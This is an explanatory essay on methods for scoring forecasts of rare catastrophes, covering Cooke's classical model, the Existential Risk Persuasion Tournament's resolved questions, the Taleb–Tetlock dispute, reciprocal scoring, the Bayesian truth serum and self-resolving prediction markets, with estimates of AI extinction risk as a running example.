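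Very small estimates may be wrong more often in one direction than the other. Morris describes a precautionary argument that if forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, we should treat the smaller figure as if it were the larger. Stan Pinsent replied in a comment that people are much more likely to say 0.001% when they mean 0.000001% than the reverse, because they hardly ever think about events that rare. If he is right, small estimates are more often too high than too low, and raising them would add to the error. His claim is a guess about psychology, and the public's answers in the two formats don't settle it, since nobody knows which format was closer to what people believed.

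Morris listed several ways to test forecasts of tiny probabilities. Researchers can check whether a forecaster's probabilities contradict one another. They can ask for comparisons instead of numbers, such as whether the risk is higher or lower than that of being struck by lightning. They can also have forecasters judge rare events in simulated worlds, where the researchers know the true probability.

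## Track records on questions that do resolve

Nobody can score a forecast of extinction in time to use the result, but the person who made it has usually answered other questions, some of which have resolved. We could judge forecasters on those questions and trust them accordingly on the rest. This works only if skill lasts from one question to the next and carries over from questions that resolve to questions that don't. Researchers have often tested whether skill lasts, but whether it carries over is much harder to test because the unresolved questions have no outcomes to score against.

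### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke of Delft University of Technology and his co-authors developed the best-known version of this idea in the late 1980s. Analysts have since used the "classical model" for nuclear safety, food-borne disease and the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat. It works like this:

1. The analyst writes about ten seed questions from the experts' own field. The analyst knows the answers or will soon learn them, but the experts don't know them.
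2. For every seed question, and for every target question that the study is really about, each expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. These three numbers divide the possible answers into four ranges.
3. The analyst counts how many true answers to the seed questions fell into each range. For a calibrated expert, the expected shares are 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.
4. The calibration score is the probability that a calibrated expert would miss those shares by at least as much through bad luck.
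5. The information score measures how narrow the expert's ranges are, compared with a flat distribution over the span of everybody's answers.
6. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. The final forecast is the weighted average of the experts' distributions.

For N seed questions, the calibration score depends on the statistic

T = 2N × Σ s ln(s/p)

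where s is the observed share of answers in a range, p is the expected share, and the sum covers the four ranges. The analyst looks up T in a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. With 20 seed questions, three experts might score as follows.

| Expert | Below 5th percentile | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above 95th | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1.00 |
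| Ranges too wide | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Ranges too narrow | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0.006 |

The information score, by contrast, rewards narrow ranges. If everybody's answers lie between 0 and 100, an expert who says 10, 50 and 90 scores about 0.04, and one who says 40, 50 and 60 scores about 1.15. But calibration scores differ by much larger factors than information scores, so calibration mostly determines the weights. With a cut-off of 5%, the expert with narrow ranges in the table gets no weight.

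### What validation studies found

Most experts do badly on seed questions. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) covers 49 studies with 516 experts, on subjects from invasive carp to political violence. Only 133 of them had a calibration score above 5%. The best expert in a study usually scored at least 10,000 times higher than the worst.

Luck could produce such gaps, so Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times, creating imaginary experts who each had a random mix of the panel's answers. If the real differences were only luck, a real panel's average calibration score should beat 95% of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20, so some experts really are better than others, at least on seed questions from the same study.

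The weights were tested by calculating them from 80% of the seed questions, scoring the weighted forecasts on the other 20%, and repeating this for every possible split. Weighting beat a simple average of the experts in 42 of the 49 studies, judged by the product of calibration and information. The weighted forecasts were less well calibrated than the simple average, with a mean score of 0.43 against 0.54, but they did better on the combined measure because they were narrower.

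This trade-off is questionable for a tail estimate. Narrower distributions usually have a lower expected shortfall (ES), and the downside of being too narrow shows up only in the rare cases that ES is meant to cover.

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) criticizes such comparisons for using the same formula to set the weights and pick the winner, and early ones for also using the same seed questions for both. Splitting the questions avoids that reuse. On the choice of formula, Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, cite a check by other researchers that used only the distance between each forecast's median and the truth. The weighted forecast was closer in 74% of cases, which is reassuring about medians but provides little evidence about tails.

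Researchers have also disputed how to split the questions. Robert Clemen, who first asked whether the weights worked on new questions, left out one seed question at a time and found that weighting did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Colson and Cooke reply that this procedure is biased. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and it lands heads five times and tails five times. Their records are equally good, so the combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst leaves out one tail, the first expert looks four times as credible, and the combined forecast gives the omitted tail only a 32% chance. Leaving out a head likewise gives that head only a 32% chance.

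Most studies also treat the seed questions as independent, although they often share a cause. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) gives the example of the same indicator in several regions. One shared surprise can then push many answers outside an expert's ranges at once. In simulations with related seed questions, the usual score rejected up to 68% of calibrated experts, when its nominal error rate was 5%. In three real studies, 18 to 21 seed questions carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If every pair of seed questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, they can't carry more information than about 15 independent ones, however many are added.

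### Seed questions are not tail questions

The classical model scores only the percentiles that experts report, so an answer just above the 95th percentile counts the same as one a thousand times higher. The three loss curves in the cybercrime example have the same 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, but their ES figures differ by a factor of ten. Three experts who each believed a different curve would get identical scores, however many seed questions they answered. An analyst could also ask for a 99th percentile, but would then need about 100 seed questions to expect one answer above it. The 49 studies had between 8 and 48 seed questions.

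Seed questions also tend to concern ordinary events, because those have known answers. Rongen, Morales-Nápoles and Kok (2024), in *Using the classical model for structured expert judgment to estimate extremes*, faced this problem when they asked seven experts to estimate the flood flow that each tributary of the river Meuse exceeds once in 1,000 years. Nobody knows that figure precisely for any river, so the ten seed questions were about the flow exceeded once in ten years, which measurements show fairly well.

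Two of the seven experts passed the 5% cut-off and received almost all the weight, but they extrapolated very differently. The top scorer put the 1,000-year flow at between 1.6 and 7.0 times the ten-year flow, depending on the tributary, while the runner-up put it at 2.0 times for all of them. We can't tell from their scores on ten-year floods whose extrapolation is better. The classical model assumes that skill carries over to larger floods. Rongen and colleagues call this one of the model's most crucial assumptions and note that different processes may produce the larger floods.

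They also point out that computer models of rivers depend on the same assumption, since modellers tune them to past observations. In July 2021 the Meuse reached its highest flow on record at the Dutch border. The model that the Netherlands used to set its flood defences had not produced a summer flow that high in 50,000 simulated years.

A ten-year flood and a 1,000-year flood are the same kind of event in the same river, but the AI questions that resolve soon mostly concern test scores, which are much less directly connected to a catastrophe.

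### The resolved questions of the XPT

Superforecasters also earned their title through their track records. Colson and Cooke note that the project that selected them in effect gave zero weight to 98% of its participants. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a chance to test whether such a record is informative about extinction.

The tournament brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for four months in 2022. The organisers rewarded participants for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group changed the other's views much. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, compared the forecasts with the outcomes in *What did forecasters get right and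 wrong*.

Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
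| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four events depend on how fast AI improved, which is the problem Calleo describes. Counted as one event, they favour the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by a factor of about three. If they were independent, the factor would be about 65.

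The experts may have given higher figures partly out of a habit of expecting fast change in their own field. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000.

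Over all 38 questions, the accuracy of the best and worst groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median forecast of many participants improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median forecast was weakly better than assuming no change, but no better than extending the trend.

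In the tournament, the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

### What the missing correlation shows

Given this result, people can't defend either the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction from AI or the AI experts' 3% by saying that the best forecasters in the tournament held that figure.

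The study's test was too weak to detect a modest link between skill and beliefs about long-run risk, so the result doesn't rule one out. If all 169 participants counted, a correlation would have to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant. Luck on a few questions also shrinks the measured correlation. If luck accounted for three quarters of the variation in accuracy scores, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15, and the study would miss it about half the time.

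The tournament's participants were also similar in skill, since almost all of them had a forecasting record or specialist knowledge. A correlation is harder to see when the sample leaves out most of the range between poor and good forecasters.

Many of the resolved questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, and these barely distinguish forecasters. If one person answers ten such questions with 1% and another answers them all with 0.1%, their total scores under the squared penalty differ by about 0.001. Moving a single answer on another question from 50% to 49.9% improves the score by about the same amount if the event doesn't happen. Yet for an AI catastrophe, the difference between 1% and 0.1% changes the floor on ES tenfold.

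People who disagree about extinction may still agree about the near future. Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. If two people give the same answers to every question that resolves by 2025, the outcomes can't change the odds of which one is right about extinction, just as quiet years can't for experts A and B. Karger and colleagues suspect that people look for confirming evidence more freely when they are less likely to be embarrassed by the result. The pattern also fits a consistent belief that the danger comes only from systems that nobody has built yet.

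Resolved questions can inform risk estimates even if no one uses them to weight forecasters. Suppose slow and rapid AI progress were the only two scenarios. The LEAP experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 at 1% under slow progress and 5% under rapid progress. Someone who accepted those figures and thought the scenarios equally likely would put the overall chance at 3%. If surprising test results then convinced her that rapid progress was 80% likely, her estimate would rise to 4.2%, but it would still depend on the experts' untested 1% and 5% figures.

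The next group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the outcome will favour the experts by a factor of nine; otherwise it will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.09.

### The dispute between Taleb and Tetlock

Even if a good record on yes-or-no questions did carry over to rarer ones, it might reflect the wrong skill for estimating losses. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader known for his writing on extreme events, argued this with two co-authors in a 2022 paper that called the superforecasting programme a "masquerade". Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who led the programme, replied with two colleagues, and Taleb answered with three new co-authors.

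Taleb's side distinguishes the chance that a loss exceeds a threshold K, written P(K), from the average loss when one counts only losses above K and treats all others as zero, written G(K). Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, relate the two by

G(K) = K × P(K) + ∫ P(x) dx, with x running from K upwards

A yes-or-no question about K gives only the first term, and when losses have a heavy tail the second can be much larger. Taleb and colleagues note that if K is the VaR and losses vary continuously, the ES is G(K) divided by 1 − α. Suppose a forecaster knows there is exactly a 1% chance that losses exceed $10 billion. If larger losses follow a power law, the ES at α = 0.99 is $15 billion for a tail index of 1/3, $30 billion for 2/3 and $100 billion for 0.9.

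P(K) and G(K) can even move in opposite directions. Suppose the chance of a loss above $10 billion falls from 1% to 0.5% while the average size of such losses rises from $20 billion to $100 billion. A forecaster who predicted the fall in probability would score well, even though the expected loss from these events had grown by a factor of 2.5. Taleb and colleagues conclude that skill at predicting P(K) provides no information about G(K). They add that when a tail is heavy enough, as they believe it is for wars and pandemics, a small error in the probability can correspond to an unlimited error in the size of the loss.

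Tetlock, Lu and Mellers reply in *False Dichotomy Alert* that they never meant to measure tail probabilities. US intelligence agencies funded the tournaments to improve analysts' judgments, and the organisers chose questions whose outcomes they expected to have probabilities between 10% and 90%. On more than 400 such questions over four years, the winning team's average squared error was 25% to 70% lower than that of the comparison groups, including a prediction market of analysts with classified information.

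They mainly argue that precaution also requires probabilities, because people can tell a story of disaster about almost any technology and someone has to decide which stories are too unlikely to act on. They illustrate this with hypothetical curves, loosely based on earlier results, in which catching 84% of real threats would mean false alarms in 50% of harmless cases for superforecasters and 67% for ordinary forecasters.

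Superforecasters' advantage helps much less when threats are rare. If one scare in a thousand is real, the same percentages mean that superforecasters raise about 600 false alarms for each real threat they catch, while ordinary forecasters raise about 800. This assumes that the advantage survives at such odds. Tetlock and colleagues concede that they have sound statistical reasons to expect the gains from their methods to fall toward zero as events get rarer, and say that nobody knows at what point this happens.

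Both sides chose examples to show how much a more accurate probability matters. Taleb and colleagues ask whether revising the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would make any practical difference. Tetlock and colleagues ask what a prudent president would have done in late 2019 if he had raised his probability of a pandemic from 1% to 10%. Both points seem right, and they are compatible, since a tenfold increase in a small probability can justify precautions that a small change in a moderate one doesn't.

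Taleb and colleagues are right that a single yes-or-no forecast doesn't determine an expected loss. Experts A and B both give a 0.5% chance of a disaster, yet their ES figures differ by a factor of 91. But "no information" goes too far, because their formula adds up P(x) over every threshold above K, and each P(x) is the answer to a yes-or-no question. A forecaster who was reliable at every threshold would know G(K). For deaths, the thresholds stop at the size of the world population, so the sum is finite. For extinction, the size of the loss is fixed, so its contribution to expected deaths is its probability times 8 billion.

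The dispute therefore depends on whether forecasters keep any skill on rare events, which Tetlock and colleagues admit they don't know. Taleb and colleagues point out that the hedge funds with the best track records were the most vulnerable in 2008, which is a reason for doubt. A fund that insures others against a crash earns a little every month, so its record looks excellent until a crash happens.

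A tournament could test this skill more directly by asking about several hundred unrelated rare events, such as coups or dam failures in particular countries, and checking how many of those given a 1% chance happened. If none of 300 independent events given that chance happened, we could say with 95% confidence that 1% was too high on average. One year might be enough, because the questions would all run at the same time. A forecaster who passed would have shown that she can tell 1% from 0.1% when she has past cases to guide her, which she would not have for an AI catastrophe.

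## Scoring forecasters against one another

Intersubjective scoring compares each forecaster's answer with other forecasters' answers instead of the outcome. An organiser can collect those answers within days, without waiting for an AI catastrophe. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) reviews more than 25 methods that pay people for answers nobody can check, and lists global catastrophes as a case where payment after the event would mean little to anyone. The organiser can settle scores against other people's answers before any disaster, so nobody gains by exaggerating the risk or reporting zero.

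Intersubjective scoring also seems to make it possible to score expected shortfall (ES) on its own. No penalty based on losses can do this, but the organiser will see another team's median ES, so squared error can score a prediction of it. The same goes for the largest possible loss. However, the forecaster's best report is now what she expects the other team to say, which may differ from what she believes about the world.

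### Predicting another team's median

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Reciprocal Scoring* that an organiser recruit forecasters with strong track records, split them into two teams that cannot communicate, and pay each person more the closer her forecast is to the other team's median.

One example of the incentive involves three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. A lazy answer is 0, a quick web search gives 100 million, and serious modelling gives 500 million. They win a prize only if all three answers match.

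If all three say 0, anyone who switches loses the prize, so nobody has a reason to change. Game theorists call this an equilibrium. Agreement on 100 million or on 500 million is also an equilibrium. The organiser cannot ask for 500 million, because that is the answer she is trying to find.

Karger and colleagues single out the careful answer by adding four assumptions:

- Anna always does the serious modelling.
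- Bob and Charlie know that at least one participant does.
- The prize is large enough to be worth the effort.
- Everyone believes that people who do the work will reach the same answer.

Bob and Charlie can then each win only by saying 500 million. Karger and colleagues conclude that this is the only equilibrium in which nobody chooses at random, but that is slightly too strong. If Bob and Charlie both say 0, neither gains by switching alone, because the other's answer would still prevent a match. Each therefore has to trust the other as well as Anna.

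One careful person matters even less when the target is a median. If eleven of the twelve people on a team say 0, the team's median is 0 whatever Anna says, and members of the other team do best by saying 0 too. For the method to work, more than half of each team has to be careful and everyone has to expect this, so it depends heavily on recruiting people with good records.

### The pull of a shared starting point

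*Reciprocal Scoring* models forecasters who each get a noisy but unbiased estimate of the truth, which is more precise the harder they work. Each forecaster wants to be close both to the truth and to the others' average. Her best report is then her own estimate, and a larger prize makes her work harder. But the model assumes that forecasters start with no prior view, so even careful forecasters may have a reason to shade their answers.

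Suppose instead that everyone starts from a published figure of 100 million deaths. Anna's research points to 500 million, and she trusts it as much as the published figure, so she believes 300 million. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. She expects the others' research to average 300 million, her best guess at the truth.
2. If they also go halfway from the published figure to their own research, their reports will average 200 million. To match them, she should say 200 million.
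3. If the others shade their reports in the same way, she should expect an average of only 150 million.
4. Each further round of this reasoning halves the distance to 100 million, until everyone repeats the published figure.

If Anna also cares about the truth, she moves only part of the way to 100 million, and a larger prize for matching moves her closer to it.

Lehmann cites a proof by Waggoner and Chen that paying people to give matching answers can at best reveal what they all know in common. In his example, two players label the same picture and score if their labels match, so a player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to type "lynx".

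### A test on questions that resolved

Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring in June 2021 on ten quantities that became known at the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, the price of oil, the temperature in Sydney and the number of earthquakes. They recruited 1,284 people online and randomly assigned them to three groups. In one group, $100 prizes went to the five people whose forecasts were closest to the outcomes. In another, the prizes went to the five whose forecasts were closest to those of 17 superforecasters. In the control group, the prizes went to five people drawn by lot.

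Each person gave five percentiles for each quantity, from the 5th to the 95th. The main measure of error was the squared distance between the 50th percentile and the outcome. A second measure used all five percentiles. The table gives each group's median error, where lower is better, rescaled so that the control group's average is 0.

| Group | Error of the 50th percentile | Error of all five percentiles | Median time spent |
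|---|---|---|---|
| Scored against outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |

On the main measure, reciprocal scoring did as well as scoring against outcomes (p = 0.40), and both did better than the control. On all five percentiles it did slightly worse than scoring against outcomes (p = 0.03).

The second measure is a poor guide to how well people judged their uncertainty. It adds up the squared distance of each percentile from the outcome, so a forecaster gets the best expected result by giving the same number five times, even when a wide range is justified. On eight of the ten questions, the typical range was wider under reciprocal scoring than under outcome scoring, and on the other two it was the same. The penalty for wider ranges could explain much of the gap.

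Neither measure is direct evidence about catastrophes. The highest percentile was the 95th, while ES at α = 0.99 averages over outcomes beyond the 99th. Every question also included a link to past data.

Lehmann objects that the experiment did not test the proposed design, because the participants predicted the forecasts of a superforecaster panel, not those of a group like their own. They could reasonably assume the panel was more accurate than they were. The organisers also rewarded the panel for being close to the outcomes, which kept its forecasts near the truth. Two teams that forecast extinction cannot be rewarded this way.

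Lehmann describes an experiment by Atanasov and co-authors on low-probability questions, in which scoring people against a combination of other forecasts improved accuracy about as much as the squared penalty did.

### Two teams and a pandemic

The second study in *Reciprocal Scoring* covered outcomes that nobody can ever observe. In August 2020, two teams of a dozen accurate forecasters estimated how many Americans COVID-19 would kill that year and the next, and how many it would kill under each of 13 policies, assuming the government imposed the policy immediately. That assumption matters because governments are more likely to order masks when deaths are high. Without it, even someone who thinks masks save lives might forecast more deaths "if there is a mask mandate" than if there isn't.

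The teams ranked the policies similarly without communicating, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. A combination of a mask mandate, mask production and a three-week stay-at-home order ranked first and was forecast to save about 48,000 lives. A $20 billion vaccine prize ranked last. Karger and colleagues found that later research supported parts of the ranking, such as the weak effect of banning only large gatherings, but provided less support for stay-at-home orders.

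The forecasts of total deaths give a better idea of the tail. The median forecast for 2020 was about 280,000, and the count was just under 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000 and the forecasters' typical 95th percentile was 300,000, but the count had already reached almost 317,000 by 29 September. A forecaster who expected this and gave a much higher 95th percentile would have lost money, because the score compared her only with the other team.

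In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven had sometimes deviated, by about 15% on average. Seven forecasters gave as a reason that their own team's median, even if inaccurate, was a good guide to the other team's. Three thought they had information that the other team lacked.

### Rewarding answers that are surprisingly common

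The psychologist Drazen Prelec published another approach in 2004, which he called the Bayesian truth serum. One proposal for pricing AI risk relies on it. Each person answers a question by choosing from a list, and also predicts what share of people will choose each answer. An answer earns a high score if it turns out to be more common than people predicted. The score for an answer is

ln(actual share of people who gave it / geometric mean of the shares they predicted)

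and a second score rewards accurate predictions of the shares.

For example, suppose all experts agree at first that a danger is equally likely to be high or low. If it is high, 60% of them will see worrying evidence, and if it is low, 20% will. An organiser asks each expert whether she has seen such evidence. An expert who has seen it puts the chance of high danger at 75% and expects half of the experts to say yes. An expert who has not seen it puts that chance at a third and expects a third to say yes. If everyone answers honestly, the scores are as follows.

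| Danger | Actual share saying yes | Geometric mean of predictions | Score for "yes" | Score for "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 43% | +0.34 | −0.34 |
| Low | 20% | 36% | −0.59 | +0.24 |

The expert who has seen worrying evidence expects a score of 0.75 × 0.34 − 0.25 × 0.59 = 0.11 for saying yes and −0.19 for saying no. The expert who has not seen it expects −0.28 for yes and 0.05 for no. Both expect a higher score from answering honestly, even though neither knows how dangerous the technology is. The method works because seeing the evidence makes an expert think such evidence is more common than other people expect.

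Prelec proved that honest answers are an equilibrium in a large enough group. His proof assumes a common prior, so people start from the same beliefs and differ only because they have seen different evidence. It also assumes that people with the same evidence draw the same conclusion. In some other equilibria, people answer dishonestly and earn at least as much.

Prelec's proof assumes a common prior, which is hard to defend for AI catastrophe. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that rational people with a common prior cannot keep disagreeing once they know one another's conclusions. The superforecasters and experts in the XPT still disagreed after months of discussion. Either they started from different beliefs or they did not reason as the theorem assumes, and in both cases Prelec's proof does not apply. Lehmann adds that published survey data often show people starting from very different beliefs,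 although no study of the truth serum has reported checking for this.

Most experiments on the truth serum also fail to test the formula. The researchers usually tell people that honesty will earn them the most, without explaining why, and this assurance could work equally well with no formula behind it. In one such experiment, people said they would donate 77% of their earnings when the question was hypothetical. With the assurance, the figure was 47%, close to the 44% that people gave when the donation was real.

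When people do understand the payments, they may exploit them. In a related game, players could see what each combination of answers would pay, and they soon settled on dishonest answers that paid more. People who received a flat fee were more honest. Lehmann concludes that the evidence is still too sparse and weak to recommend these methods for policy.

### A market that settles itself

A prediction market normally pays its traders when the event happens or fails to happen. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed one that pays them according to the last forecast:

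1. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts and reports a probability.
2. After each report the market closes with a fixed chance, such as 5%, so it lasts 20 reports on average.
3. When it closes, each forecaster except the last few earns an amount that depends on how much closer she moved the probability to the final forecast.
4. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee.

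For example, suppose the current forecast is 2%, a forecaster raises it to 5%, and the final forecast is 6%. Her payment is 0.06 × ln(5/2) + 0.94 × ln(95/98), or about 0.026 units. If the final forecast is 2% instead, she loses about 0.012 units.

The last forecaster's report can stand in for the truth because she has seen everyone else's report as well as her own evidence. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium at every stage if each forecaster believes the others are honest. Forecasters have no incentive to all repeat the opening figure, because they earn nothing unless they improve on it.

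The proof assumes that forecasters are rational and share a prior, that the pool is large enough for most of them to be many steps from the end, and that their pieces of evidence are independent once the outcome is fixed. People who forecast AI catastrophe often read the same papers and safety tests, so one mistake there could mislead them all. The final forecast would then contain the mistake, and scoring against that forecast would reward whoever introduced it early. Srinivasan and colleagues also warn that when outcomes have a fat tail, the probabilities of extreme outcomes may be hard to elicit, with potentially catastrophic consequences.

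### What the XPT found

The XPT asked participants for their own forecasts and for predictions of what superforecasters and experts would say. The Forecasting Research Institute tested bonuses for people who predicted others accurately and wrote persuasive explanations. It wanted to find out whether skill at predicting others is an early sign of reliable long-range forecasts.

The tournament asked forecasters for their own beliefs and their predictions of others' forecasts separately, so a dissenter could score well by knowing that others disagreed with her. She cannot do this under basic reciprocal scoring, because her one answer has to serve as both her belief and her prediction. The drawback of separate questions is that she has no direct reason to think hard about her own forecast when she is scored on predicting others.

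Participants who predicted others' forecasts well gave lower estimates of risk from every source. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports the estimates of the risk of human extinction by 2100 from all causes.

| Group | Most accurate fifth at predicting others | Least accurate fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.4% | 7% |
| Experts | 1.1% | 32% |

Whom one trusts would affect ES only among the superforecasters. If the loss is the number of deaths by 2100, a 0.4% chance of extinction makes ES at α = 0.99 at least 3.2 billion, and a 7% chance makes it the whole population. Both expert figures are above 1%, so ES is the whole population whichever one is used.

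*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* suggests that people who predict others best plausibly understand their opponents' arguments best. In their 2025 paper on the tournament, Karger and colleagues found that the people most convinced of AI risk overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of it. They count this as further support for their suspicion of confirmation bias.

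The pattern could also arise without any difference in understanding. Psychologists have found that people tend to overestimate how many others share their opinions. They call this the false-consensus effect. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction at 1%. If everyone assumed that superforecasters agreed with them, a person who believed 0.4% would misjudge that median by 0.6 percentage points and a person who believed 7% would misjudge it by six. The people with the highest estimates would then make the worst predictions of superforecasters' views, whatever the true risk. A fairer test would compare people whose estimates are equally far from the median, some above it and some below.

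The scores also depend on who took part. A reader commenting on the institute's announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters, and suggested that the experts who took part were unusually open to unorthodox beliefs. The views that participants had to predict may therefore have been unusual for experts. People who predict those views well may not predict events well. On the questions that have resolved, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate.

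### Mistaking a forecast of answers for a forecast of the world

A prediction of other people's answers can easily be mistaken for the probability of an event. One question in the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. It asked respondents what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match to reality. In 2025 the institute reported the answers as if they were probabilities of the scenarios. After readers pointed out the mistake, it corrected both its report and *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the survey.

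A respondent's best forecast of the panel's share can differ a lot from her own probability of the event. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance of rapid progress. She expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it does not, because the descriptions leave room for argument. Her best answer under squared error is the average share she expects, which is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 20% = 26%. Her best answer under absolute error is 20%.

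The confusion would also affect estimates of catastrophe. LEAP's later figures for 2050 are 1% under slow progress and 5% under rapid progress. If these were the only two scenarios, a reader who took 26% as the chance of rapid progress would calculate an overall risk of 2.0%, while the respondent's own belief would imply 1.4%.

### Errors that everyone shares

If all forecasters make the same mistake, every method in this section rewards them for it. Suppose twelve forecasters in two teams all accept expert A's table, in which the disaster costs $100 billion. Each reports an ES of $55 billion and earns a perfect score, even if expert B is right and the true ES is $5,005 billion.

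Suppose one of the twelve has discovered a danger that convinces her that B's table is right. Under reciprocal scoring she still does best by reporting $55 billion, because she expects the other team to report it. The organiser never learns that anyone believed in the larger disaster. This is a serious weakness for estimates of tail severity, since warnings about an unprecedented event are likely to start with a few people.

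Karger and colleagues reply that large teams make private knowledge rare. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same information, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. The forecaster should therefore assume that the other team has it too. But if each person's chance is only 1%, the chance that they all miss it is 61%. If an AI company keeps a result secret, enlarging the team does not help. Anyone who does find the information must also persuade enough teammates to move the median.

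They also suggest that organisers recruit people with records of good judgment, because forecasters who expect the other team to be biased might copy the bias. To discourage laziness, organisers can require visible contributions to team discussions and reward good explanations. Keeping the teams anonymous and adding more of them makes it harder for friends to agree on answers in advance.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, accept that agreement between teams "is no guarantee of truth" and may come from shared misconceptions. They call intersubjective scores a silver standard, to be trusted only where they reduce noise or bias or help predict events that can be checked. They would therefore ask each team to predict the other's answer to each long-range question, and also test the teams on questions that resolve within a few years. They expect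 accuracy to fade more slowly over time for forecasters who are scored against each other, because quick feedback keeps people careful, but they say nobody yet knows how fast it fades.

They also warn that the method fails if forecasters can guess the other team's leanings instead of researching the question. In AI risk those leanings are public. Anyone asked to predict superforecasters' estimate of the risk of extinction from AI can look up and report the XPT's median of 0.38%.

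## Accountability without outcomes

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not act on estimates of AI catastrophe if nobody can score them. A state that restricts what people may do owes them a justification, so a policymaker who relies on a probability must be able to explain where it came from.

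Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways to convince a sceptic that a probability is sound, and they think all three fail for extinction from AI:

- **Past cases.** An insurer estimates a driver's risk from accidents among similar drivers. For AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.
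- **Theory.** Physics supports estimates of asteroid risk, but nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government.
- **The forecaster's record.** If someone who calls elections accurately announced that aliens would land within a year, her record would not make us believe her. Records also barely register a habit of overestimating rare events.

The estimates vary widely, as we would expect from this argument. In the XPT, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer.

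### Replies to the objection

A reader of the essay gave the most direct reply. Narayanan and Kapoor reject restrictions on AI development as unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. The reader asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. They want policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked whether those policies should also do some good if the risk is high.

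A second reply is that a decision made without a number still implies one. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion a year and would halve the chance of the disaster, which experts A and B both put at 0.5%. The precaution would save an average of $0.25 billion a year by A's table and $25 billion by B's. A government that rejects the precaution is acting as if A were right, or as if a disaster of the size B fears had a chance below 0.02% a year. It may never have discussed either figure. Requiring every policy to pay off even when the risk is negligible has the same effect, because it rules out any precaution whose only benefit is to prevent the disaster.

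Narayanan and Kapoor add that scoring rules raise estimates. A forecaster who is unsure of a probability does best by reporting the average of the values she considers possible, which can be far above the middle one. If she thinks 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% are equally likely, her best report is 0.37%. But calculating the expected number of deaths requires the average. With 8 billion people at stake, the average gives about 30 million deaths, while the middle value would give 8 million.

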